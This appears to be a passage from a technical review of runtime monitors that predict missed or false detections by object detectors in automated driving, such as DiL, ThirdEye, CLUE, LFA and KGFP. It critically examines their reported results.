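Giloni and colleagues tested DiL on eight detectors, using nine sets of images that they call use cases. Three of the detectors were one-stage (YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOF), three were two-stage (Faster R-CNN, Grid R-CNN and Double Head R-CNN), and two were multi-stage (Cascade R-CNN and Cascade RPN).

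None of the nine sets consists of driving data. Five are for detectors trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and four are for detectors trained on Superstore, a set of 20 supermarket products seen from a shopping trolley. Two sets are clean. The other seven contain hidden objects, objects from unfamiliar classes, or adversarial patches, which are printed or digital patterns designed to make a detector miss an object. Six of the seven have only 100 images each.

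The table gives the average DiL score for each set, then the detectors' recall with the fixed and the adjusted threshold. Recall is averaged over the three types of detector. The last column gives precision with the adjusted threshold and, in brackets, its relative change.

| Images | DiL score | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.94 (0%) |
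| COCO, pasted occlusion | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.92 (+3.4%) |
| COCO, realistic occlusion | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.95 (+1.6%) |
| COCO, unfamiliar classes | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.52 (+3.2%) |
| COCO, adversarial patches | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.92 (+1.3%) |
| Retail, clean | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 (0%) |
| Retail, occlusion | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.99 (+0.2%) |
| Retail, unfamiliar products | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.95 (+0.6%) |
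| Retail, adversarial patches | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.96 (+0.8%) |

All seven abnormal sets have much higher average scores than the clean sets, and the detectors found more objects in each of them. The largest reported increase in recall is 260%, for unfamiliar products, but recall rose from 0.16 to 0.43, which is only about 170%. Precision did not fall in any set, which is surprising given the lower threshold. According to the supplement, false-positive rates with the adjusted threshold were 3% to 4% on clean COCO images and 15% to 30% on COCO images with unfamiliar classes.

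The gain in recall is weaker evidence for DiL than it seems. For the threshold tests, Giloni and colleagues switched from Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives higher scores even on clean images. The average score was 0.49 for clean COCO images and 0.63 for images with realistic occlusion. With α at 0.2, these averages lower a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 0.40 for clean images and 0.37 for occluded ones, so most of the reduction applied to clean images too.

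A fixed threshold of 0.4 might have recovered many of the same objects, but the tests compared the adjusted threshold only with the original one. The original thresholds were also strict. On COCO, they were 0.5 for one-stage detectors and 0.8 for the rest, compared with the 0.3 that Miller and colleagues used in their study of missed objects. A stricter threshold discards more correct boxes, so lowering it can recover more.

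### An empty road scores 1

If the detector outputs no boxes, the entire map counts as outside the boxes, so B equals C and the score is 1, whatever the map shows. On an empty road at night, for example, the map might have only a faint response spread over the asphalt. DiL would still give this scene the highest possible score, lower the threshold by the full 0.2, and trigger a warning in any monitor based on it.

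This property may also explain much of the 0.91 average for unfamiliar classes. The detectors missed the target object in 63% to 84% of those images, depending on the type of detector, and many of the images may have had no boxes at all. If 80% had no boxes and so scored 1, and the rest scored 0.5, the average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A detector could then average close to 0.91 even if its map had no bright patch at the object.

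The two sums behind the score help to show whether it rises for the intended reason. These are the averages for three of the COCO sets:

| Detectors | Images | Whole map (C) | Outside boxes (B) | DiL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | Clean | 0.0110 | 0.0024 | 0.22 |
| One-stage | Realistic occlusion | 0.0047 | 0.0025 | 0.53 |
| One-stage | Unfamiliar classes | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.93 |
| Two-stage | Clean | 0.114 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
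| Two-stage | Realistic occlusion | 0.149 | 0.065 | 0.45 |
| Two-stage | Unfamiliar classes | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.91 |

For two-stage detectors, the response outside the boxes was about six times as high on images with realistic occlusion as on clean images. This fits the idea that the map reveals missed objects. For one-stage detectors, the response outside the boxes was almost the same in both sets, and the score rose because the response inside the boxes was much weaker. The sets contain different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but a high score evidently doesn't always mean more evidence of objects outside the boxes.

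The choice of images also limits the conclusions. Giloni and colleagues made the realistic occlusion images with the image generator DALL-E 2 and kept those in which a range of detectors often missed the hidden object. So the tests can't show whether the method responds to occlusion or to missed objects. A monitor for a car would also have to avoid raising an alarm when the detector finds a half-hidden pedestrian.

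### Missed objects that leave the score low

The argument from inner inconsistency works only if the objectness layer responds to the missed object. If the layer doesn't respond to the pedestrian, the map has no bright patch at her position and the score stays at about 0.12. The layer might not respond to the deer, since training may have taught the detector to treat animals as background.

Giloni and colleagues claim that abnormal scenes often prevent a detector from proposing an object, so uncertainty methods applied to the final boxes are too late to catch the miss. If so, DiL has a similar problem, because a weak response in the proposal network also weakens DiL's map. In most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced in Faster R-CNN, a proposed region did cover the object, but a region can pass the objectness filter without producing a bright patch on the map.

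The evidence against uncertainty methods is also mixed. Faster R-CNN missed the target in 93% of realistic occlusion images without dropout sampling and in 68% with it, so some of the missed objects must have been recoverable.

Very small objects are also hard to catch because they barely change the score. If a map has 100 units, 12 of them outside the boxes, a missed distant pedestrian might add only 3 more. The score would rise from 0.12 to 15 / 103 = 0.15, too little to stand out. Giloni and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM++ for small objects because its maps are more detailed. But Grad-CAM++ also raises the scores of clean images, which narrows the gap between a normal score and one that triggers a warning.

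The score can also fail to reveal a missed object when the map has a bright patch there. The supplement describes failures in which the missed object lay inside another object's box. In the street scene, the van's rectangular box might cover most of the pedestrian's visible half. DiL would then count the response at her position as evidence for the van. A "cyclist" box around the deer has the same effect, because DiL depends only on whether a box covers the response, not whether its label is correct.

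### ThirdEye: unusual attention maps

Another method compares the whole map with maps from normal driving, without using boxes. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) does this for DAVE-2, a network that converts a camera image into a steering angle. DAVE-2 does not detect objects, so ThirdEye predicts when the car will leave the road, not which object a detector has missed.

ThirdEye uses attention maps, a kind of saliency map that shows which pixels most affect the steering angle. To reduce random speckle, it adds noise to 20 copies of each image and averages their maps. It then reduces each map to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried three options for this number: the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and a second network's error in reproducing the map. The second network learned only from maps of normal driving, so it should reproduce unusual maps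 less accurately.

ThirdEye fits a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets the warning threshold at the value that 95% of them should stay below. This requires no examples of failures. However, with one score per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a minute.

The researchers tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator at 30 mph. Across 71 laps, the car left the road 349 times, because of bad weather or light in some laps and deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 in others. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images and ignores the steering network. The table gives results for the version of ThirdEye that uses changes between frames, averaged over warnings one to three seconds before the failure:

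| Cause of failure | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and light | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle was clearest when the network was faulty but the weather was normal. SelfOracle detects little that is unusual in such images, but the network's attention may still change before the car leaves the road. A detector can similarly miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street, which is a reason to examine its internal workings. However, ThirdEye's precision was low, and in bad weather about two-thirds of its warnings were false.

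These results come from one steering network, one simulator and one kind of attention map. On a busy street, a detector's maps would also change whenever a car or pedestrian came into view, so a change between frames might be a poor sign of errors. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls ThirdEye's scores only a proxy for true uncertainty. It also questions whether a car could compute the maps fast enough while driving.

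### Checking a "person" box for body parts

Some explanations can expose a false detection instead of a missed object. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023), Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues check whether a box contains the parts its label implies. Their monitor treats the detector as a black box, using only the image and the detector's output.

The monitor crops the box from the image and applies a filter that keeps edges and removes most of the effects of colour and lighting. A small network then scores the presence of ten parts, five belonging to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A second network chooses a class from these ten scores alone. This design is called a concept bottleneck model. If the chosen class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm.

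If the detector draws a "person" box around a post, the monitor might find no head, arm or leg and reject the label. An engineer could then read the part scores to see why. Unlike a saliency map, the scores correspond to named features that the engineer can check in the picture.

In simulated fog, the edge filter raised the monitor's accuracy on test images of people from 35% to 85%. On clear images, it reduced accuracy from 89% to 87%.

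Keser and colleagues then tested the monitor on two detectors, YOLOv5 with COCO photographs and SqueezeDet with KITTI street scenes. They counted a detection as false if its IoU with every real object of that class was too low, so misplaced boxes also count. The table uses an IoU limit of 0.5 for people and COCO cars, and 0.7 for KITTI cars. Precision and recall refer to the monitor's alarms about false detections.

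| Test | People: precision | People: recall | Cars: precision | Cars: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, not fine-tuned | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| KITTI, not fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| KITTI, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Without fine-tuning, the monitor caught very few false detections. Errors in the COCO labels were part of the problem. The researchers inspected more than 50 supposedly imaginary objects that the monitor had accepted, and most were real objects with missing or inaccurate labels. The monitor was right to accept those, so its true recall for imaginary objects is probably higher than the table shows.

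Fine-tuning on KITTI raised recall sharply, but it required labels for SqueezeDet's correct and false boxes in about 3,700 images. This adapted the monitor to one detector's mistakes, so it might do worse after an update to that detector. Fine-tuning can also change what the network's part scores respond to. A high "arm" score might then reflect a pattern common in false detections, which would make the explanation less faithful.

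Even an accurate part score may not show whether a box is correct. A box around half a person is misplaced if the other half is in plain view, but correct if a van hides it, and the monitor can't tell which is true from the cut-out image alone. A deer also has a head, a torso and legs, so a box that wrongly labels a deer as a person might pass the check.

### Which errors each monitor can catch

The part check runs only when the detector has drawn a box. Therefore, Keser (2023) concludes in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that this kind of monitor can find false detections but not missed objects. He plans to build such checks into the detector to address both kinds of error.

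The monitors for object detectors cover different errors:

| Error | Rahman and colleagues | DiL | Keser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | If it causes a strong response | If it causes a strong response outside all boxes | No |
| False detection on background | No | No | If the expected parts are absent |
| Wrong class | No | No | If the parts suggest another class |
| Misplaced box | No | If much of the response lies outside the box | Mainly after fine-tuning |

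A false detection can even lower the DiL score, because the extra box may cover some of the map's response. ThirdEye doesn't fit in the table because its warnings concern the car's steering and can't be traced to one of these errors.

An engineer could combine DiL with the part check. DiL would lower the threshold when much of the map's response lies outside the boxes, and the part check would remove false detections among the additional boxes. But if DiL recovered the half-hidden pedestrian's box, the part check might reject it because the cut-out image might show only a head and one arm.

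## Explaining why a warning was raised

When a part check rejects a "person" box, the scores show an engineer which body parts were missing. Most other warnings are a single number. High entropy or a high DiL score doesn't show whether the cause is the darkness, the parked van or an unfamiliar animal.

A saliency map of the detection shows which parts of the image led to the label, so it doesn't explain why the detector was unsure. Suppose the detector does draw a "pedestrian" box around the half-hidden woman, with a confidence of 0.45. A map explaining the label might highlight her head and arm, while a map explaining the low confidence might highlight the edge of the van, which hides her legs.

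*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a model is uncertain, engineers should explain the uncertainty instead of the prediction. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on random factors in training, such as the starting weights, and any explanation of that prediction would then depend on them too.

### Which part of the image lowers competence

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, look for the regions that make an image classifier less competent. Competence here means the probability that the classifier's label is correct. Their score is an estimated lower bound:

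competence ≥ P(label is correct, given a familiar image) × P(image is familiar)

The score is the product of two factors. The first comes from a calibrated classifier, and the second comes from the Mahalanobis distances between the image's features and the training classes. If the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the score is 0.27. A low score can therefore reflect ordinary uncertainty, an unfamiliar image or both.

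The researchers compared five ways to find the responsible regions. They used simulated pictures of the moon with astronauts and buildings, German speed limit signs showing 20 km/h, and pictures of a park pavilion. The training images contained none of these things. The researchers marked the unfamiliar pixels by hand and measured the share of all pixels that each method classed correctly:

| Method | What counts against a region | Moon | Signs | Park |
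|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Low competence on that piece of the image alone | 71% | 22% | 38% |
| Masking | Low competence when the rest of the image is hidden | 84% | 48% | 35% |
| Perturbation | Competence rises when the region is altered | 84% | 84% | 38% |
| Gradients | Small changes to its pixels would strongly affect competence | 82% | 84% | 77% |
| Reconstruction | A second network fills it in badly from its surroundings | 96% | 92% | 76% |

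Reconstruction did best overall and took about 0.1 seconds or less per image. On the signs, it classified 92% of pixels correctly, but a map that marked nothing would have scored about 96%, since the reported rates imply that the unfamiliar digit "2" covers only about 3.5% of the picture. Reconstruction found 58% of the digit's pixels, and only 26% of the pixels it marked belonged to the digit. A "2" looks much like the "3" in the training signs, and a deer that resembles a cyclist might cause the same difficulty.

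Pohland and Tomlin also tried ten ordinary saliency methods, which explain why a model chose its label. On the moon pictures, none of these methods marked more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels, while reconstruction marked 89%. This supports explaining the warning separately from the label.

Reconstruction doesn't use the competence score, so the unfamiliar parts it highlights in an image may not be what lowered the score. The gradient method uses the score directly, but on the signs it often gave the familiar "0" more weight than the "2".

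These methods have been tried only on classifiers, and Pohland and Tomlin leave object detection to future work. They also tested only on images with clearly unfamiliar content, so the results don't show whether a map would pick out the van that hides a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

### Conditions written as rules

Darkness or fog affects the whole picture, so a map of regions does little to explain a warning. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead learn readable rules for when a detector misses objects. Their monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a scene can belong to a group to any degree between 0 and 1.

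To learn the rules, the researchers ran a YOLOv5 detector on labelled BDD100K driving images and recorded whether it missed an object in each one. They described each image by its weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness, with two yes-or-no entries for blur and low contrast. Taking one image at a time, the monitor predicts whether the detector missed an object, compares its prediction with the record and learns from the result.

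If the conditions resemble an existing group, the monitor updates that group and its rule. If they resemble none, it starts a new group. It can also merge groups or drop those that contribute little to its predictions. Each group has a typical example, called a prototype, and a scene's membership is

μ = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the scene's distance from the prototype and σ describes how widely the group spreads. A scene at distance σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at twice that distance has a membership of 0.2.

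Training on 6,127 images produced ten groups, two of which the monitor associated with missed objects. In words, the rule for one of them is:

IF the conditions resemble clear weather, a city street at night, brightness 18.2, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12, THEN expect a missed object.

The "then" part is a weighted sum of the conditions, and a high sum predicts a miss. An engineer can look at the prototype image, check the rule and forbid the detector's use in those conditions. Salvi and colleagues wrote exclusions for both groups in a standard format for specifying where an automated car may operate.

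A rule of this kind describes a pattern across many images and doesn't identify the cause of any single miss. If the detector misses a pedestrian behind a van at night, the explanation based on the rule would be that it was night, even if the detector would also have missed her at noon. The other unreliable group, overcast city streets by day, gives an engineer little idea of what went wrong.

### The stopped car

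Salvi and colleagues apply their monitor to a scenario in which a car has stopped ahead. A tracker retains objects between frames, so one missed detection does no harm. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car, and five more misses lead to a crash. Their calculation uses a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames per second, so the automated car travels 1.1 metres per frame. It travels about 16 metres during the 14 misses, which last 1.4 seconds.

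Their safety calculation multiplies three numbers for the eight groups they consider reliable:

- The chance of coming upon a stopped car in a given frame is 1.1 / 500 = 0.0022, on the assumption that there is one every 500 metres.
- The estimated rate of missed detections is 0.232, which includes an allowance for sampling error.
- The chance that a miss leads to a crash is set at 1.

The product is 0.00051 per frame, or one crash about every 2.2 kilometres. This is extremely pessimistic because it treats a single miss as a crash and ignores the tracker. If misses in successive frames were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of 0.232¹⁴, roughly one in a billion. But successive frames resemble one another, so the true risk lies between these extremes, and we can't determine where from single images.

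Salvi and colleagues also compared their monitor with others on images from the permitted conditions. The table gives each result as a percentage of images. A miss is "hazardous" if it occurs in the region ahead of the self-driving car where a stopped car matters.

| Monitor | Misses: caught | Misses: not caught | Misses: false alarms | Hazardous: caught | Hazardous: not caught | Hazardous: false alarms |
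|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The fuzzy monitor raised the fewest false alarms, but it caught only about 4% of the images with a miss and none of the hazardous ones. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors do. They attribute the low figures to the permitted conditions, which already exclude the worst scenes and so leave little to gain. This explanation is hard to accept for misses in general, since the detector still missed something in about 41% of the images. The rules are more convincing as a readable description of where a detector performs poorly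 than as a warning system.

### The smallest change that removes the uncertainty

Another way to explain uncertainty is to show what would have to be different for the model to be sure. CLUE, the method that Antorán and colleagues introduced, searches for an input that is close to the original but gives low uncertainty. It minimises

L = H(x) + d(x, x₀)

where x₀ is the original input, x is the altered one, H is the model's uncertainty and d measures how much has changed.

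Suppose a model's uncertainty about a blurred figure is 0.9. Sharpening the outline of the legs might lower the uncertainty to 0.2 at a distance of 0.3 from the original, for a total of 0.5. Replacing the whole figure might lower it to 0.1 at a distance of 0.9, for a total of 1.0. CLUE would select the version with sharper legs because its total is lower, and the difference between that version and the original would mark the legs as the source of the uncertainty.

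Changing the pixels directly can lower the uncertainty by adding what looks like meaningless noise. CLUE avoids this with a generative network, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers and turns these lists back into realistic inputs. The search starts with the original input's list, converts it into an input, measures the uncertainty and the distance from the original, and adjusts the list to reduce their sum. It repeats these steps for at most 35 rounds.

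CLUE was tested on four tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. In a user study with two of the tabular datasets, machine-learning students saw one case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new case. Their accuracy was 82% when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when another person had chosen it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from a simple gradient step. The study was small, with ten students for each version, but it tested whether people understood the model's uncertainty rather than whether they liked the explanation.

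No published version of CLUE appears to handle object detectors. To build one, an engineer would need a generative network good enough for street scenes and a way to follow one detection while the image changes. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak generative network alters details simply because it can't reproduce them. Such a network might erase a distant pedestrian, and the explanation would then wrongly show her as the source of the uncertainty. For an unfamiliar input, CLUE returns the nearest familiar one, so it might turn the deer into a cyclist. An engineer could learn from this what the detector confused the deer with, but a driver could easily misread it.

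One input can also have several such explanations. CLUE can find some of them by starting from slightly different points, and its successor, *δ-CLUE* (2021), is designed to produce diverse sets of them.

### Causes described in words

Someone shown an altered image still has to work out what changed. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) gave this task to LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts images. They provided a description of the classifier's training data, the image that received a low competence score and, in some tests, a similar image that received a high one, then asked the model to explain the low score.

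The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the images to have one of six problems: an unfamiliar object or digit, altered brightness, contrast or saturation, added noise, or coarse pixels. They used 100 images per problem from the moon scenes and 100 from the speed limit signs, and checked by hand whether each explanation named the true cause. The table shows the percentage of correct explanations, with ranges for three ways of making the second image:

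| Cause | Moon, one image | Moon, two images | Signs, one image | Signs, two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or digit | 8 | 21–28 | 2 | 0–1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 7–10 | 4 | 12–21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8–13 | 0 | 1–3 |
| Saturation | 1 | 7–14 | 0 | 11–14 |
| Noise | 6 | 73–82 | 10 | 64–74 |
| Coarse pixels | 91 | 77–87 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 19 | 35–37 | 19 | 29–31 |

With one image, the model was right 19% of the time, barely better than the 17% it would get by always giving coarse pixels as the cause. Adding a second image helped mainly with noise. The explanations also included invented details, and some reversed the cause, for example by confusing the roles of the two images.

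Fine-tuning on a few thousand images with correct explanations raised the average to between 96% and 100%, even without a second image. Those examples probably covered the same six problems, so the model may have learned to choose from a short list, and a car can meet problems that are not on it. The study also used classifiers rather than object detectors. Each image had only one known problem, but a missed pedestrian may be both half hidden and badly lit.

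When nobody knows the true cause, researchers can at least check whether a description depends on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which combine images with text, on driving questions they have answered wrongly. The models give a yes-or-no answer and the visual evidence for it, and the paper compares their responses with and without the image. If a model describes a pedestrian at the kerb when it has received no image, the description must come from the wording of the question or from patterns learned in training. This check can expose invented evidence, but a description that depends on the image may still name the wrong cause.

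*FSDAM* (2025) reports a related problem in a system that produces both an attention map and a written explanation. Some explanations sounded plausible but had little support in the regions the map highlighted. In other cases, the map and the text each seemed plausible but supported different reasons for the same driving decision.

A description can also leave out information that is present in the model's internal values. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trains simple classifiers, called probes, on these values. If the model answers wrongly and a probe can't tell from the values whether a pedestrian is present, the paper calls the error a perceptual failure. If the probe can tell, the paper calls it a cognitive failure, because the information was in the model but missing from its answer. An engineer might address a perceptual failure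 by improving the part of the model that processes images, and a cognitive failure by improving the training that links images to language.

### When the explanation is uncertain

Dropout sampling and ensembles can produce several different saliency maps for one detection. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) calls the variation between these maps explanation uncertainty. CLUE and the other methods above instead explain why a prediction is uncertain.

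The variation is easy to measure. For each pixel, the engineer calculates the mean and standard deviation of its saliency across the maps. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation. Suppose four networks detect the same pedestrian and give two of the pixels these values:

| Pixel | Saliency in the four maps | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
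|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her head | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Edge of the van | 0.8, 0.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

The maps are similar at her head but differ at the van. The coefficient is less useful in the background, where the mean is so close to zero that even tiny differences produce a large value.

A large spread can arise because the four networks rely on different parts of the image, in which case each map could be faithful to its own network. With D-RISE, the random masks also add chance differences, which more masks would reduce.

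Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye propose two tests of whether the spread is meaningful. It should grow as the tester randomises more of the network's weights, and it should be larger for a network trained on random labels. On a table of house prices, ensembles passed both tests with the two explanation methods tried. Dropout passed only one test with each method, and DropConnect failed both tests with both methods. The spread therefore depends on how the engineer produces the variation as well as on the explanation method.

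There appears to be no published study of this spread for object detectors. Matching boxes between runs would also be a problem for such a study.

### Why a stable map can be wrong

Maps from different runs can agree because they share a flaw. A pattern that comes from the structure of the network or the outlines in the picture will appear in every run, so the spread will be small even though the pattern has nothing to do with what the detector learned.

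*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports such patterns in a sanity check that randomized the weights of three detectors. With guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive contributions, the maps for Faster R-CNN still showed a checkerboard after all the weights were randomized, and the maps for SSD, a one-stage detector, still traced sharp edges. Only the maps for EfficientDet-D0, a newer detector, became noise, as they should.

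The researchers conclude that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of explanation method. They judged the maps largely by eye on 15 images, so the ranking of the detectors is tentative. The checkerboard still shows that repeated runs can't replace a test of faithfulness.

Even tests of explanation uncertainty can miss this problem. In one of Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's examples, a small image classifier with random weights produced almost blank explanation maps, and the map of their standard deviation was almost blank too. The spread had apparently fallen, although it should rise in this test. The researchers still counted the method as passing because the maps no longer resembled the originals. An engineer who looked only at the spread would have trusted an explanation of a network whose learned weights had been randomized.

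## Testing warnings against actual detection errors

A warning can be false even when its explanation is convincing. To find out how often warnings are right, engineers run the detector and its monitor on recorded images that people have labelled, use the labels to find the detector's errors, and compare those errors with the warnings. Engineers can't use DiL's average scores for this because they describe whole sets of images, not individual misses.

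### Marking detections, objects and frames

Software first pairs each detection with the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most. It uses each object only once and accepts a pair only if the IoU reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5. Unpaired objects count as missed, and unpaired detections count as false. If the detector's box for a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.45 with the hand-drawn box, the pedestrian counts as missed when the minimum is 0.5 but as found when it is 0.4.

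An engineer can then mark each detection, object or frame as right or wrong. Marking detections suits signals such as MetaDetect, which score one box at a time, but only marking objects accounts for each one the detector missed. In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues describe a monitor that looks for individual missed objects, but it must be trained on examples of them and works much like a second detector, which adds computation. Many monitors therefore assess whole frames, and a frame counts as an error if the detector missed at least one object in it.

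When a whole frame is labeled an error because the detector missed at least one object, busy scenes are more likely to count as errors. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, 5% of frames with one object will count as errors, compared with 64% of frames with 20 objects. A monitor could do fairly well on such labels by estimating how crowded the street is. A correct warning about a frame also doesn't show where the missed object is.

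Labels based on missed objects leave out false detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017) justifies this by saying that test drivers notice false detections more easily, because the car brakes or swerves for nothing, and that detectors of the time missed objects far more often than they made false detections. But Keser and colleagues warn that false detections can cause sudden jerks and rear-end crashes, so even a monitor that found every miss would cover only part of the danger.

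### A missed pedestrian that average precision hides

Some earlier monitors used a different label. *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021) describes a monitor that predicts when a frame's mean average precision drops below a critical threshold. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) avoids this label because averaging over classes can hide a missed object.

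Suppose a frame shows six vehicles and four people. The detector finds everything except the half-hidden pedestrian and draws no false boxes.

| Class | Labelled objects | Found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| People | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

Precision for people stays at 1 up to the detector's maximum recall of 0.75, so the area under the curve is 0.75. The mean over the two classes is 0.875. This is above the critical threshold of 0.5, so the frame counts as correct, and a monitor trained with this label is taught that the frame has no error. Under the missed-object label, the same frame counts as an error because one person has no match.

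A threshold of 0.9 would catch this miss. It would not catch one pedestrian missed among twenty, because the mean would then be 0.975.

### Three monitors with three definitions of a miss

Three monitors from 2026 use missed-object labels, and none of them changes the detector. One is Layer Feature Attention (LFA). *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) introduces the second, KGFP, and *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes the third, a LiDAR monitor.

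| | LFA | KGFP | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Faster R-CNN and DETR | YOLOv8 | CenterPoint |
| Test data | KITTI and BDD100K driving images | COCO photographs, and pictures in six unfamiliar styles | nuScenes LiDAR scans |
| Objects that count | Vehicles and people | People only | Eight kinds of road user, up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side |
| An object is missed without | A box of its class with an IoU of at least 0.5 | A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 | A detection of its class within 3 m |

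The tasks differ so much that a higher AUROC for one monitor doesn't mean that it is better than another.

### LFA: combining layers of a camera detector

LFA takes feature maps from the four stages of a detector's backbone. Early stages respond to fine detail and later ones to larger patterns. LFA averages each feature map over the whole image, which gives between 256 and 2,048 numbers per stage, and then converts these into four lists of equal length. An attention module weighs and combines the lists, and a small classifier uses the result to predict whether the detector missed an object in the frame.

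Keser and Knoll trained the detectors on one part of each dataset, trained LFA on the detectors' errors in a second part, and tested LFA on a third. The separation matters because a detector makes fewer errors on images it was trained on, so those errors are a poor guide to its behaviour on the road.

They compared LFA with three simpler monitors. One uses only the detector's confidence scores, one uses the last stage of the backbone, and one uses that stage with weak activations removed. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of error frames that the monitor missed at its chosen threshold.

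| Data and detector | Confidence | Last stage | Last stage, processed | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854, 18% | 0.891, 6% | 0.887, 6% | 0.912, 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735, 31% | 0.793, 20% | 0.772, 46% | 0.842, 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798, 42% | 0.774, 33% | 0.770, 39% | 0.805, 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701, 17% | 0.697, 4% | 0.699, 7% | 0.716, 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but on BDD100K it leads the plain confidence scores by less than 0.02. The low shares of missed errors are hard to judge because the paper gives no false-alarm rates, and a monitor that warned about every frame would miss no errors.

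In Keser and Knoll's tests, processing the activations increased the share of missed errors in three of the four combinations and left it unchanged in the fourth. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, 2023) had reported that processing reduced missed errors on BDD100K by 14%.

With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed more than three times as many errors as the monitors that use only the last stage. Keser and Knoll attribute this to a shortage of error frames, but their results suggest that error frames were common. If their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, refer to error frames, the last-stage monitor caught 94% of the errors and 96% of its warnings were right. Together with an AUROC of 0.891, these figures are possible only if more than half of the test frames contained a miss, in which case even warnings issued at random would be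 right more than half the time.

Some of LFA's false alarms occurred on frames with unlabelled distant vehicles. Keser and Knoll suggest that LFA can identify gaps in the labels. In their examples, though, the detector had found these vehicles, so a warning about a missed object was still false.

LFA adds less than a millisecond of computation. Keser and Knoll trained a separate version for each dataset and tested it on unseen images from the same dataset. They report no test of a version trained on KITTI and used on BDD100K, so the claim that the method "generalizes beyond KITTI" means only that it can learn from another dataset.

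### KGFP: comparing the detector with a general image network

A detector's internal values may look normal even when it misses someone. KGFP therefore uses a second network, DINO, which learned general visual patterns from unlabelled images. KGFP converts the features of YOLOv8 and DINO into two lists of 64 numbers and computes their cosine similarity. It learns to make the lists similar when YOLOv8 found everyone in an image and dissimilar when YOLOv8 missed someone.

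A similarity below KGFP's threshold of 0.843 triggers a warning. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never have a similarity above that threshold, so an input that confuses both networks should also trigger a warning.

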